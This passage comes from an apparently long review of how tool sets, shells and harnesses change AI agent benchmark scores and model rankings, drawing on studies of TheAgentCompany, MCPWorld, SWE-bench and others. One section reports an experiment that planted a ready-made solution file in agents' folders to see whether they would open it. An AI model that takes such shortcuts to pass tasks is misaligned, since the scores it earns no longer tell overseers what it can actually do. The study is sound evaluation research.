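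The way Liu and colleagues built the tasks may also have narrowed them. When the materials for a new task were not enough to verify a fact the answer needed, the researchers changed the task's goal or found other materials. When a reference solution failed, they revised the materials, the task description, the environment, the solution or the grader. These repairs were sensible because they kept broken tasks out of the benchmark, but changing a goal to fit the available materials may move the task further from the job it was meant to represent. Another 85 tasks come from existing benchmarks and carry over their designers' choices.

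The results also show that an agent may not do as well on the missing tasks as on the ones it was given. Liu and colleagues call 148 of the tasks routine because the agent can follow stated rules or standard procedures. The other 43 are strategic and require the agent to work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. Claude Haiku 5.5 beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the routine tasks by 77.7% to 66.9%, but loses on the strategic ones by 25.6% to 41.9%. Over the whole benchmark, Haiku completes 126 tasks and Sonnet 117. If the designers had only had tools for the strategic tasks and had dropped the rest, Sonnet would have come first. This reversal does not depend on workarounds. The ranking in example (a) likewise applies only to the tasks that the tools cover.

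### What coverage leaves out

Coverage measures whether a route exists, not how easy it is to follow. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examines 10,831 MCP servers and finds 3,449 cases where a description gives the wrong meaning for one of a tool's inputs, and 3,093 with no description of what the tool returns. If the description of the shop's refund function said that the amount was in cents when the function expected dollars, an agent might refund a hundred times the right amount. The route would still exist, so $d$ would stay the same, but $p$ would fall. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *More Vulnerable than You Think* by removing descriptions while keeping the tools, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.9% to 62.4%.

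A broken function is a harder case. If the refund function sometimes times out, $p$ falls. If it always returns an error, the kettle task becomes unreachable even though the shop still lists a refund tool, so a count based on the tool list would overstate coverage. The designers then need to repair a function rather than think of a new one, as they would for a missing tool.

Designers can also divide the same functions into tools in different ways. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) built four versions of each of nine simulated settings, all with the same functions and data. In the smart home setting, the agent gets eight single-purpose tools, four broader ones, two that separate reading from making changes, or a single tool that does everything. With the single tool, the model has to specify the whole request in the tool's inputs. The reference solution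 for one task, securing the house for the night, takes eight calls with the single-purpose tools but three with the four broader ones. Although coverage is the same in every version, the nine small models tested completed about a third more tasks with four tools than with one.

Tools can also raise $p$ by doing part of the task for the agent. TAE-Bench supplies trained models as tools for recognizing text, finding objects in pictures, turning charts into tables and transcribing speech. An agent that calls them to audit receipts may show that it can choose evidence and apply a policy without showing that it can read a photograph. Liu and colleagues intend this division, leaving the agent to choose evidence, apply rules and plan. Jia and colleagues made some of their tools by packaging code that solved particular tasks, which risked a more extreme version of this. They removed tools that served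 only one task, even though keeping them could have given more tasks a useful tool.

"Coverage" has another meaning in some papers. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use it for the variety of tool sequences in a benchmark's correct solutions. The shop's 100 refund tasks would have low coverage in that sense, because they all need much the same sequence, while the tools' coverage of the tasks would be 100%.

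Some tasks count as covered only because the agent doesn't need a tool. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of. The agent wrote a program that reloaded the photograph unchanged, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try. Guo and colleagues tested two such agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, on questions about photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. They also gave the questions to each agent with its tools turned off, and to a separate model trained without tool use. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 had solved with tools, 93% were also solved by at least one of these alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96%.

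## What happens to scores when only the tools change

Researchers test whether an agent's score depends on its tools as well as its skill by giving one model the same tasks several times and changing only the tools.

### Five interfaces on the same tasks

Mak and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University did this in September 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, where the agent works with a simulated software firm's chat, file store, code repository and project tracker. One task is to screen résumés from the file store against hiring requirements in the chat. They also used all 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, most of which require a written answer, such as a contract review, based on a folder of documents.

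The study compares five tool interfaces. With typed tools only, the agent can call 60 functions on TheAgentCompany or 20 on APEX-Agents. With programmatic tool calling, here called restricted programs, it calls those same functions from code. The other three interfaces give the agent a shell, either alone, with the typed tools, or with a folder where it can save its own tools for later tasks. The task text, base prompt and stopping rules are the same in all five.

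The scores give partial credit. TheAgentCompany awards it at checkpoints, and on APEX-Agents a model checks the work against a list of criteria.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Restricted programs | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
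| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell and saved tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

For Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, replacing the typed tools with a shell raised the score from 44.9% to 69.4%, and the share of fully completed tasks from 24.1% to 50.6%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only 0.4 points apart with typed tools and 2.3 points apart with a shell. If a leaderboard showed 45% and 69% without listing the tools, readers would probably conclude that the second score came from a much better model. On APEX-Agents, the shell adds 7.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.8 points for GPT-5.5, which is still more than the gap between the models. However, these two models happen to score alike, and the effect of the tools would look smaller compared with the gap between either of them and a much weaker model.

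The shell agents scored higher without processing more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On an average TheAgentCompany task, Opus 4.8 processed 264,000 tokens with a shell and 945,000 with typed tools.

Giving agents the typed tools as well as the shell made no detectable difference to their scores. The average change was -0.6 points on TheAgentCompany and -0.2 on APEX-Agents. The typed tools evidently let these models do little that they could not already do from the command line.

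The shell, however, allowed agents to do much that the functions did not. None of the 60 functions runs a program, so agents cannot use them to test code directly, and the shell's lead is largest on the software engineering tasks. Agents that could save their own tools wrote scripts to recognize text in scanned PDFs and to create OpenDocument files. Mak and colleagues list no typed equivalent for these scripts.

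Corporate law, one of the three fields in APEX-Agents, shows the smallest differences between interfaces. Failures on APEX-Agents look similar under all five interfaces. Agents leave out requirements, misapply professional rules or get numbers wrong, and having a shell does little to prevent errors such as misreading a contract.

### Reach or combination

A shell could help for two reasons. It lets an agent combine many steps in one action. It also extends the agent's reach, meaning the information it can get and the changes it can make. Restricted programs help to separate these explanations, because they let the agent combine calls without extending its reach. The shell's total gain over typed tools then splits into two parts:

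$$S_{\text{shell}} - S_{\text{typed}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{programs}} - S_{\text{typed}})}_{\text{combination}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{shell}} - S_{\text{programs}})}_{\text{reach}}$$

Mak and colleagues ran both models on every task under every interface, so they could average the per-task differences. The brackets in this table give 95% confidence intervals.

| Average difference in points | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
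|---|---|---|
| Restricted programs minus typed tools | +3.5 [0.8, 6.2] | -1.5 [-3.9, 0.9] |
| Shell minus restricted programs | +21.2 [17.0, 25.5] | +7.7 [5.2, 10.2] |

If restricted programs were as easy to use as the other interfaces, reach would account for about 86% of the shell's gain on TheAgentCompany and all of it on APEX-Agents.

The restricted programs seem to have been harder to use than direct typed calls. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of the programs reported success, compared with 93.3% of direct calls. Bundling calls explains only part of this drop, because a program typically contained two typed calls, and two independent calls that each succeed 93.3% of the time would both succeed 87% of the time. Mistakes in the code may explain some of the rest. The programs might have scored higher with fewer failures, so the 3.5-point estimate may understate the value of combining calls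 and the 21.2-point estimate may overstate the value of reach. This matters less on APEX-Agents, where 86.2% of programs succeeded, close to the 90.9% for direct calls, and the shell still led by 7.7 points.

Agents may also do better with the shell because they have had more practice with it. Mak and colleagues note that developers train leading models to use a shell, whereas the 60 functions were new to the models. If that practice helps an agent on a task that both interfaces allow, the decomposition would wrongly attribute the gain to reach.

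Combining calls can help more when a task needs a long chain of them. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares direct calls with restricted programs on a standard test of function calling, and 11 of 14 models did at least as well with programs. Programs led by 18.8 points in chains of 12 or more calls but had no such advantage in short chains. The small gain on TheAgentCompany therefore reflects its tasks as well as the interface.

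The size of the total gain depends on who wrote the tools. Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 functions for TheAgentCompany themselves, and another team might have included one that runs code and found a smaller gap. On APEX-Agents, where the typed tools came with the benchmark, the shell's average gain was 6.2 points, compared with 24.6 on TheAgentCompany, though the tasks also differ. Any shortcuts to answers that Mak and colleagues failed to find and close would also inflate the shell's lead.

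### The same comparison with other people's tools

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) used unmodified, popular open-source MCP servers for three business platforms rather than writing the typed tools themselves. Across 729 tasks, four models scored between 32.9% and 39.2% with these tools and between 72.7% and 78.7% with a shell.

One of their tasks is to order an iPad Pro through a company's internal catalog. The agent with typed tools finds the tablet but has no function for placing an order, so it files a support ticket instead and fails. The shell agent first gets the ordering service's address wrong and formats its request incorrectly, but it recovers and places the order.

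The number of tools is a poor guide to how much an agent can do with them:

| Platform | Typed tools | GPT-5.4 with typed tools | GPT-5.4 with a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 18.5% | 77.0% |
| GitLab | 81 | 47.9% | 71.3% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 62.8% | 70.0% |

ERPNext's seven tools can create, read, change or delete any kind of record. Most of the 83 ServiceNow tools do one narrow job each, and many of the tasks need something that none of these tools does.

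To find the cause of the gap, Bechard and colleagues counted only the tasks that every interface could express, and part of the gap disappeared. Some remained because a tool could exist but not let the agent fill in the field or run the search that a task needed. They then gave the agent a single typed tool that could send any request to the platform, which closed nearly the whole gap. Practice with shells cannot explain this result, because the tool is not a shell. The result is therefore better evidence that reach matters than the comparison with restricted programs, though it comes from different tasks. The size of the gap, about 35 to 40 points, reflects these particular servers more than typed tools in general.

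Some tasks are also out of reach for an agent with a shell. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in a browser. The shell agent sent a seemingly correct request and got a success response, but nothing changed because the feature depends on data stored in the browser. It failed every task of this kind. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shell agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that a browser agent did not, and the browser agent solved 51 that the shell agent did not. Some of these differences are due to chance, since two runs of the same agent would also differ on some tasks. Still, replacing typed tools with a shell changes the limit that tools place on benchmark scores but does not remove it.

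### When the tools cover everything

If tools affected scores only through gaps in coverage, two complete toolsets would give the same result. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) partly test this in *TheMCPCompany*. They adapted 175 tasks from TheAgentCompany and built 1,668 typed tools for that benchmark's four services, mostly by converting every function in a service's own API into a tool. They then checked by hand that the tools were sufficient for the tasks.

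Six models attempted the tasks in three setups, all of which included a shell and a Python interpreter. In the first, the agent used a text-based web browser. In the second, it had to search the full collection for the tools it needed. In the third, it received a short list of tools that the researchers had picked for that task. Compared with the browser setup, the average score was 5.4 points higher when the agent searched for tools and 13.8 points higher when it received the short list.

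The full collection contains every tool on the short lists, so missing tools can't explain the 8.4-point difference between those two conditions. For GPT-5-mini the difference was 17 points, from 32.1% to 49.3%. Part of the difference may arise because a list of the necessary tools hints at how to solve the task. The rest comes from the work of finding tools and its side effects. For example, when asked to send somebody a direct message, GPT-4.1 might first find a tool for posting in a channel, then post there and tag the person.

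In the previous section's model, a larger collection can lower $p$, the success rate on tasks with a direct route, while $d$, the share of such tasks, stays at 100%. A designer who adds hundreds of functions to make a toolset complete may therefore lose some of the benefit. The loss was small for GPT-5, at 2.1 points.

These results also qualify the finding that typed tools add nothing to a shell. Here, typed tools helped agents that already had a shell, although the tools replaced a browser rather than simply being added. The models were also about a year older than those Mak and colleagues tested, and may have been less likely to contact the services directly from the command line.

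### Taking the shell away

The experiments so far mostly replace one way of acting with another, whereas *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes a tool, the shell. The benchmark has 201 tasks in ten desktop applications, including a code editor, a note-taking program and a flashcard program. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with three toolsets: control of the screen, mouse and keyboard; MCP tools for each application; and both together. They first ran the benchmark with a shell in all three toolsets, then reran all of it without the shell.

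| Toolset | Success with a shell | Success without a shell | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mouse and keyboard | 70.65% | 67.00% | -3.65 |
| MCP tools | 53.23% | 43.00% | -10.23 |
| Both | 75.12% | 65.50% | -9.62 |

The loss was greatest on hard tasks, which take a person more than ten steps on screen. With both kinds of tools, the agent completed 23 of the 45 hard tasks with a shell and 13 without one. On easy tasks, the agent that worked through the screen did slightly better without a shell.

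Gaps in tool coverage can explain the drop for the agent with MCP tools. Most of the servers came from volunteers and other third parties, and they offer only some of each application's functions. An agent with a shell can work around some of the gaps, for instance by editing an application's settings file when no tool changes the setting. But even when this agent had a shell, Yan and colleagues attributed 48% of its failures to insufficient coverage.

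The agent with screen control had fewer gaps in what its tools could do, because people had recorded themselves completing every task on screen, and that fits its smaller loss. But the agent with both toolsets had the same screen control, so every task should have remained possible for it without the shell, yet it still lost 9.6 points. It probably lost routes that were quicker or more reliable. Speed mattered because each attempt had a limit of 300 seconds, and the agent that worked through the screen ran out of time in 19% of its failures even with a shell. A list of the agent's tools would show a route as available even if it took too long to finish within the limit.

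According to the setup notes, the runs without a shell also lacked the file-editing tool, so the drop may combine the effects of losing both.

Yan and colleagues warn that shell access may significantly confound comparisons of agents across benchmarks. Their success rates were much higher than those in earlier work on desktop agents, which they attribute partly to shell access, along with easier tasks and the chance to recover from mistakes. Someone comparing 75% on MCPWorld with a lower score from a benchmark without a shell could mistake this difference in tools for progress in models.

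### Tools that make little difference

Taking tools away can raise an agent's score. When Guo and colleagues turned off the tools of two image agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, DeepEyesV2 scored higher on nine of the 15 benchmarks.

An unchanged average can hide changes in both directions. For the questions on which DeepEyesV2 had called a tool, Guo and colleagues compared each answer with the same agent's answer when its tools were off:

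| DeepEyesV2's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 52.3% |
| Wrong both times | 29.0% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% |
| Wrong only with tools | 9.4% |

The tools apparently corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. Some of these changes may have little to do with the tools, since an agent can answer the same question differently on a second run.

Guo and colleagues then edited the recorded runs to find out which part of a tool call mattered. In one version they kept the agent's code but deleted its result before the agent gave its final answer, and in another they did the reverse. On questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 got the same questions right or wrong as before in 90.8% of cases when only the code remained, and in 85.8% when only the result did. Writing the call seems to have influenced this agent more than reading the result. Thyme showed the opposite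 pattern, by a small margin. A rise in score when an agent gets a tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool's function was useful.

These findings limit premise 1 without refuting it. They concern two agents, which could answer most of the questions by looking at the picture and thinking. A task like refunding a kettle, however, requires a tool. Scores depend more on tools when the tasks require more that the model cannot supply itself.

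Some tools make no difference because agents ignore them. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied five models that work through a web browser on simulated websites, such as a shop and a forum. They added tools from three existing systems. People wrote the tools in one system, which averaged 437 per site, and models wrote those in the other two, which averaged 88 and 8.

On the WebArena benchmark, the human-written tools raised the success rates of all five models by 12.4 to 19.6 points. The model-written tools had smaller and less consistent effects, and mainly helped weaker models. In the system with 88 tools per site, agents never used a large share of the tools. Many of the unused tools combined a long and very specific sequence of clicks into one function, such as searching for products and marking them as on sale. Few other tasks required those sequences.

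Lou and colleagues conclude that the number of tools in a set matters less than the range of website functions they cover and how well they work together. The agents' tool use supports this. They used at least two different tools on 52% of tasks with the human-written set and 18% with the set of eight, and used none on 11% and 45% respectively. The agents could always use the browser instead, so the human-written tools probably raised scores by giving them better ways to get results that were already possible.

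The three systems also came with different harnesses. Without any added tools, GPT-5 scored 52.9% in one, 39.2% in another and 36.5% in the third. Its scores with tools therefore cannot be compared directly across systems, and only the change within each system shows the tools' effect. Agents also used more steps and tokens per task with the human-written tools, largely because they had to search through so many functions.

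### Higher scores with less exploration

Tools can also change how an agent behaves in ways that its score does not show. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use helpful information they were not looking for. They took programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software, and put a complete solution to each in the agent's working folder as "solution.sh". They recorded whether the agent saw the file's name and whether it then opened or ran the file.

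Two models attempted the tasks in two harnesses, first with only a shell and then with a shell and a file-editing tool. The editor added no new capability, since an agent can already edit files from a shell. Success rates still rose in all four combinations of model and harness, and they also rose on the original tasks, which had no planted solution. A well-designed tool can evidently make a common job more reliable even when the agent could already do it. On TheAgentCompany, however, adding typed tools to a shell produced no detectable gain.

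In the same four combinations, agents that had seen the solution file were less likely to open it when they had the editor. For one model, a version of Cohere's Command A, the probability fell by 13.7% to 48.3% of its previous value. The researchers had not included the editor in their additional training of this model, so they suspect that the habit comes from earlier training. They conjecture that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away, whereas one with only a shell has to look around first.

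On a benchmark that reports only success, the editor is an improvement. A researcher who wants to know how an agent would cope on an unfamiliar machine might prefer the lower-scoring agent with only a shell, because it pays more attention to what it finds. The difference is one of degree, because agents with only a shell also left the file alone most of the time.

Engländer and colleagues found no case in which an agent rejected a planted solution as suspicious, which would have been a good reason to leave it alone. They had a model read the reasoning from runs in which agents saw a planted solution and did not use it, on these tasks and on two other benchmarks. Typically the agent's reasoning did not mention the solution at all.

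## Whether fixed tools still allow fair comparison of models

According to premise 3, one score with one toolset can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the model's skill. But people mostly use benchmarks to compare models, which takes at least two scores. If two models take the shop test with the same four tools and score 54 and 42, the tools alone can't explain the difference. Premise 3 would then be true but wouldn't matter for the comparison, since missing tools would lower every score without changing the ranking.

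### The case for a standard test bench

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers test every model through one standard harness, in environments that always reset to the same state. Its clearest analogy is the wind tunnel. Engineers can compare two wing shapes there at the same air density, temperature and flow speed, so that only the wing changes, though the tunnel isn't meant to reproduce real flight.

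The proposal fixes "mechanism, not content". The mechanism includes how the harness builds prompts, stores the history and reads the model's tool calls. The content is the tasks, the environment and the tools. Zhu and colleagues think benchmarks should be free to offer different tools, because the right tools depend on what a benchmark is meant to test. The shop's designers could therefore keep their four functions, but they would have to declare them in a standard format and make sure the environment is solvable. If "solvable" means solvable with the supplied tools, the second requirement would rule out the address task.

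Giving every model the same tools can be difficult. OpenAI's interface rejects a type of tool input that Google's accepts, so a designer may have to rewrite a tool's definition before both companies' models can use it. Some models also lack a built-in format for tool calls and write them as ordinary text. A strict harness records a call with a stray comma as a failure, while a lenient one repairs and runs it. A shared mechanism for handling calls would at least apply the same rule to every model.

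Zhu and colleagues accept that a controlled test is less realistic than real work. They compare it to a written exam, which gives comparable results across candidates, and add that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice.

When every model uses the same tools, any score difference too large to be chance must come from the models, but a model can score higher either because it is better at the tasks or because it happens to suit the tools. A benchmark with one toolset therefore ranks models only for that toolset, just as wind tunnel tests at a single speed rank wings only for that speed. A wing that performs best at low speed may do worse than another at high speed.

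### What cancels out in a comparison

The score of model $m$ with toolset $t$ can be written as

$$S_{m,t} = c + a_m + b_t + g_{m,t}.$$

Here $c$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much better the model does than other models on average, and $b_t$ is how much higher scores are with this toolset than with others on average. The last term, $g_{m,t}$, is the interaction: how much better or worse this model does with this toolset than the other terms predict. The difference between two models with the same toolset is

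$$S_{1,t} - S_{2,t} = (a_1 - a_2) + (g_{1,t} - g_{2,t}).$$

The toolset's average effect $b_t$ cancels out, so the objection to premise 3 is partly right, but the interaction remains. Running more tasks with the same toolset would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two brackets but would never separate them.

Changing the harness can shift models' scores by the same amount or by different amounts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that show both effects. On a small set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22. The scores for o4-mini differed by nearly 48 points between the two harnesses, so its score relative to theirs changed.

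Missing tools can cause an interaction when one model is better than another at finding workarounds. Interactions can also arise when no tools are missing.

### Tools that help one model and burden another

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested four models with two toolsets and kept the rest of the harness fixed. One toolset was a shell, and the other was the same shell plus seven predefined tools for reading, writing, editing, listing, finding and searching files, and for fetching web pages. Three of the models are from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and the fourth is Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion.

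| Benchmark and toolset | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, predefined tools | 25.2% | 44.0% | 65.8% | 68.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, shell only | 10.2% | 42.4% | 69.4% | 45.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, predefined tools | 13.5% | 28.1% | 44.9% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only | 3.4% | 23.6% | 50.6% | 43.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Mistral comes first with the predefined tools, 2.8 points ahead of the largest Nemotron, but falls 24 points behind it with only a shell. Both models get the same tools in each test, but which one scores higher depends on the tools. Without the predefined tools, Mistral loses 23.2 points and the largest Nemotron gains 3.6, which shifts the gap between them by 26.8 points. Mistral's 2.8-point lead amounts to 14 tasks out of 500 and could be chance, but the 24-point deficit is far too large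 to be explained that way.

Both toolsets include a shell, so a model should be able to do nearly the same tasks with either. The predefined tools mainly change how reliably each model completes them. The smallest Nemotron often called tools it hadn't been given. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and its average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Fan and colleagues think the model was repeating patterns of tool use from its training instead of expressing the same actions as shell commands. With only a shell, Mistral ended 32.8% of its SWE-bench runs without editing a single file, compared with 1.2% when it had the predefined tools.

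The predefined tools seem to hinder the largest Nemotron. With only a shell, its SWE-bench score rose by 3.6 points, a statistically significant gain, and its cost per task fell by 53%. It also made 32% fewer calls, apparently because it combined several operations in one command. The shell-only gains for this model and for Mistral on Terminal-Bench, which has only 89 tasks, are not statistically significant.

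Besides supplying the predefined tools, the harness checked Python files for errors after each edit and blocked changes to any file that the agent had not read. Fan and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the whole interface rather than to the number of tools.

These results weaken the examination analogy, because a model can do badly in a shell-only examination and still do well in a job that supplies tools it knows how to use, as Mistral does on SWE-bench. Mistral's low score does show a real weakness in programming through a shell, which a good programmer arguably ought to manage. But neither row of the table alone measures how well a model programs with any reasonable set of tools.

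### How large the interaction usually is

A 26.8-point interaction between two models shows that the effect can be large, but not how often it is large. *Model or Scaffold* (Bulut, 2026) estimates the effect's usual size from public leaderboards for two programming benchmarks. The harnesses on these leaderboards supply their own tools, so Bulut's harness effects include the effects of tools, prompts and retries.

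Bulut used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test takers are agents and the questions are tasks. If $P$ is the chance that run $a$ solves task $j$, then

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_a - b_j,$$

where $\theta_a$ is the agent's ability and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a full unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Bulut then split ability into three parts:

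$$\theta_a = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{harness}} + \delta_a.$$

The last part, the pair term, is what the model and harness do not explain separately. Each part has a variance, which measures how much it differs from run to run. Dividing each variance by the sum of all three gives the share of the differences in ability attributed to the model, the harness or the pair.

Separating the first two parts requires a crossed design, in which the same model runs in several harnesses and the same harness runs several models. If a company tests its model only in its own harness, and nobody else uses either, the results determine only the sum of $\mu$ and $\gamma$. A good model in a mediocre harness could produce the same results as a mediocre model in a good one. Most of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has this problem, with 93 of its 111 models appearing in only one harness.

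Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a smaller set of runs. He kept removing runs whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness had only one model, until no such runs remained. This left 35 of the 166 runs, covering ten models and ten harnesses. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard has more overlap between models and harnesses even before filtering, with 29 of its 55 models appearing in more than one harness.

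| Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

Bulut distrusts the 38% in the first row because, for most of those runs, the division of ability between model and harness depends on the statistical method's assumptions rather than the data. The second row is more trustworthy but imprecise. Its 95% intervals are 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pair. The Terminal-Bench intervals are much narrower. For example, the model's is 82% to 93%.

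Besides the interaction, the pair term includes chance and any difference that the leaderboard does not record, such as a newer version of a harness, so the interaction's own share may be smaller than 4% or 5%. The interaction can still be large for particular models. In a harness from the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53%, its best result among the crossed runs, but GPT-4o scored only 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. Such cases rarely changed the order of two models. When Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two harnesses, the order reversed in two of 15 comparisons, and both gaps were small.

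These results support the objection to premise 3, at least for programming benchmarks. But a share of variance depends on which models are compared. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their success rates range from 0.4% to 79.2%, which makes nearly any other influence look small. In the crossed runs, a typical pair effect would raise an agent's chance on a task from 50% to about 64%, which could easily determine which of two models of similar ability scores higher. The data also come from teams that chose their models and harnesses together, so Bulut does not treat the shares as causal effects.

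*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes a small experiment with three models chosen because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 each attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three harnesses, which differed mainly in how they managed the history, recovered from errors and checked the model's work. Each model came first in one harness. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. But the winning margins were only 0.5 to 2.5 points, and 0.5 points is one attempt out of 200, so chance may have caused some of the reversals.

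The 7.8 does not contradict Bulut's figures, because the models on his leaderboards span three years of progress, while these three were nearly equal to begin with. A benchmark with a fixed toolset will usually rank a strong model above a weak one, but it is least reliable for comparing the closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard.

The interaction may also be larger outside programming. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and estimated how closely model rankings from two harnesses agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they browse websites. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

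### A study in which every agent had the same tools

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest harness effect. Its evaluation framework, Corral, has environments in eight scientific areas, such as simulating molecules, planning chemical syntheses and identifying the ions in a solution. The agent gets between six and 16 specialized tools, depending on the area. In the ion task, for example, it can add reagents, heat the sample or perform a flame test. The study tested three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, in two harnesses and produced more than 25,000 runs.

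Ríos-García and colleagues first measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each area with separate multiple-choice questions. They then fitted a regression that predicted success on the agent tasks from these abilities, the area and difficulty of the task, the harness, and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, area and difficulty for 30.1%, the harness for 1.5%, and the length of the descriptions for 0.1%. The researchers conclude that progress will require better base models rather than more work on harnesses.

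The 1.5% measures the difference between two ways of writing a tool call, either as tagged text alongside the model's reasoning or in the model provider's built-in format. It doesn't measure how much the tools themselves matter. Ríos-García and colleagues count tools as part of the environment, and every model and harness had the same ones for a given task, so the tools can't explain any of the variance within a task, however important they are.

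Tools differ between areas and sometimes between levels, so the 30.1% may include part of their effect. In the atomic force microscope tasks, the higher levels remove a tool that optimizes images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always succeeded at the first level and never at the third or fourth. But the higher levels also give less guidance and set harder goals, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the drop came from removing the tool.

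Ríos-García and colleagues list several limitations of their study, including the simple harnesses, the small number of models, the fixed budget of 20 to 40 model calls per task and malformed responses from some models. They do not list the completeness of the tools, though they do document the limits of individual tools. For example, they warn in the full description of a tool for searching a database of spectra that the tool may miss some chemical similarities. Agents in the main runs received only brief descriptions without these warnings.

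The 1.5% is also an average that conceals an interaction. On three tasks that involve training a machine-learning model, with five attempts at each, the two call formats gave these success rates:

| Call format | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged text | 73% | 73% | 0% |
| Built-in format | 100% | 53% | 80% |

With identical tools, GPT-4o easily beats GPT-OSS-120B in one format and loses to it in the other. Ríos-García and colleagues found malformed responses in 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, compared with 0.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and did not repair them. They compared eight versions of their regression, but none includes a term for the interaction between model and harness. If one model does better in a harness and another does worse, the two effects therefore partly cancel out in the estimated harness effect.

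### Disclosure

Researchers disagree about how to handle these interactions. Zhu and colleagues want one standard harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts a fixed harness as one valid way to compare models, but warns that any standard will suit some models better than others. It asks instead that every score come with a "Harness Card", a structured description of the setup. The card's section on tools would list each tool, the inputs it accepts and how it reports errors.

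With a card stating that the shop agent had only four tools, readers would know not to compare its score with one from a larger toolset. They still would not know how the ranking would change with other tools, because nobody has run that test. To measure this kind of effect, the paper proposes testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with everything else held constant. The same design works for toolsets.

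### What a crossed test of models and toolsets would need

Existing experiments supply parts of such a test. Fan and colleagues crossed four models with two toolsets, but both toolsets included a shell, so coverage barely varied. Mak and colleagues varied coverage across five interfaces, but their two models scored almost the same. Bechard and colleagues' comparison on three business platforms comes closest because it included four models and typed tools with large gaps. The best and worst models were about 6 points apart both with typed tools and with a shell, which suggests that the missing tools lowered all four scores by about the same amount. The models' ranking could still have changed between the two.

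A fuller test would need more toolsets, because two can show that an interaction exists but not how large it typically is. Hardy and colleagues' formula for the reliability of a ranking makes this precise. With toolsets in place of harnesses, it becomes

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MI}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{nk}},$$

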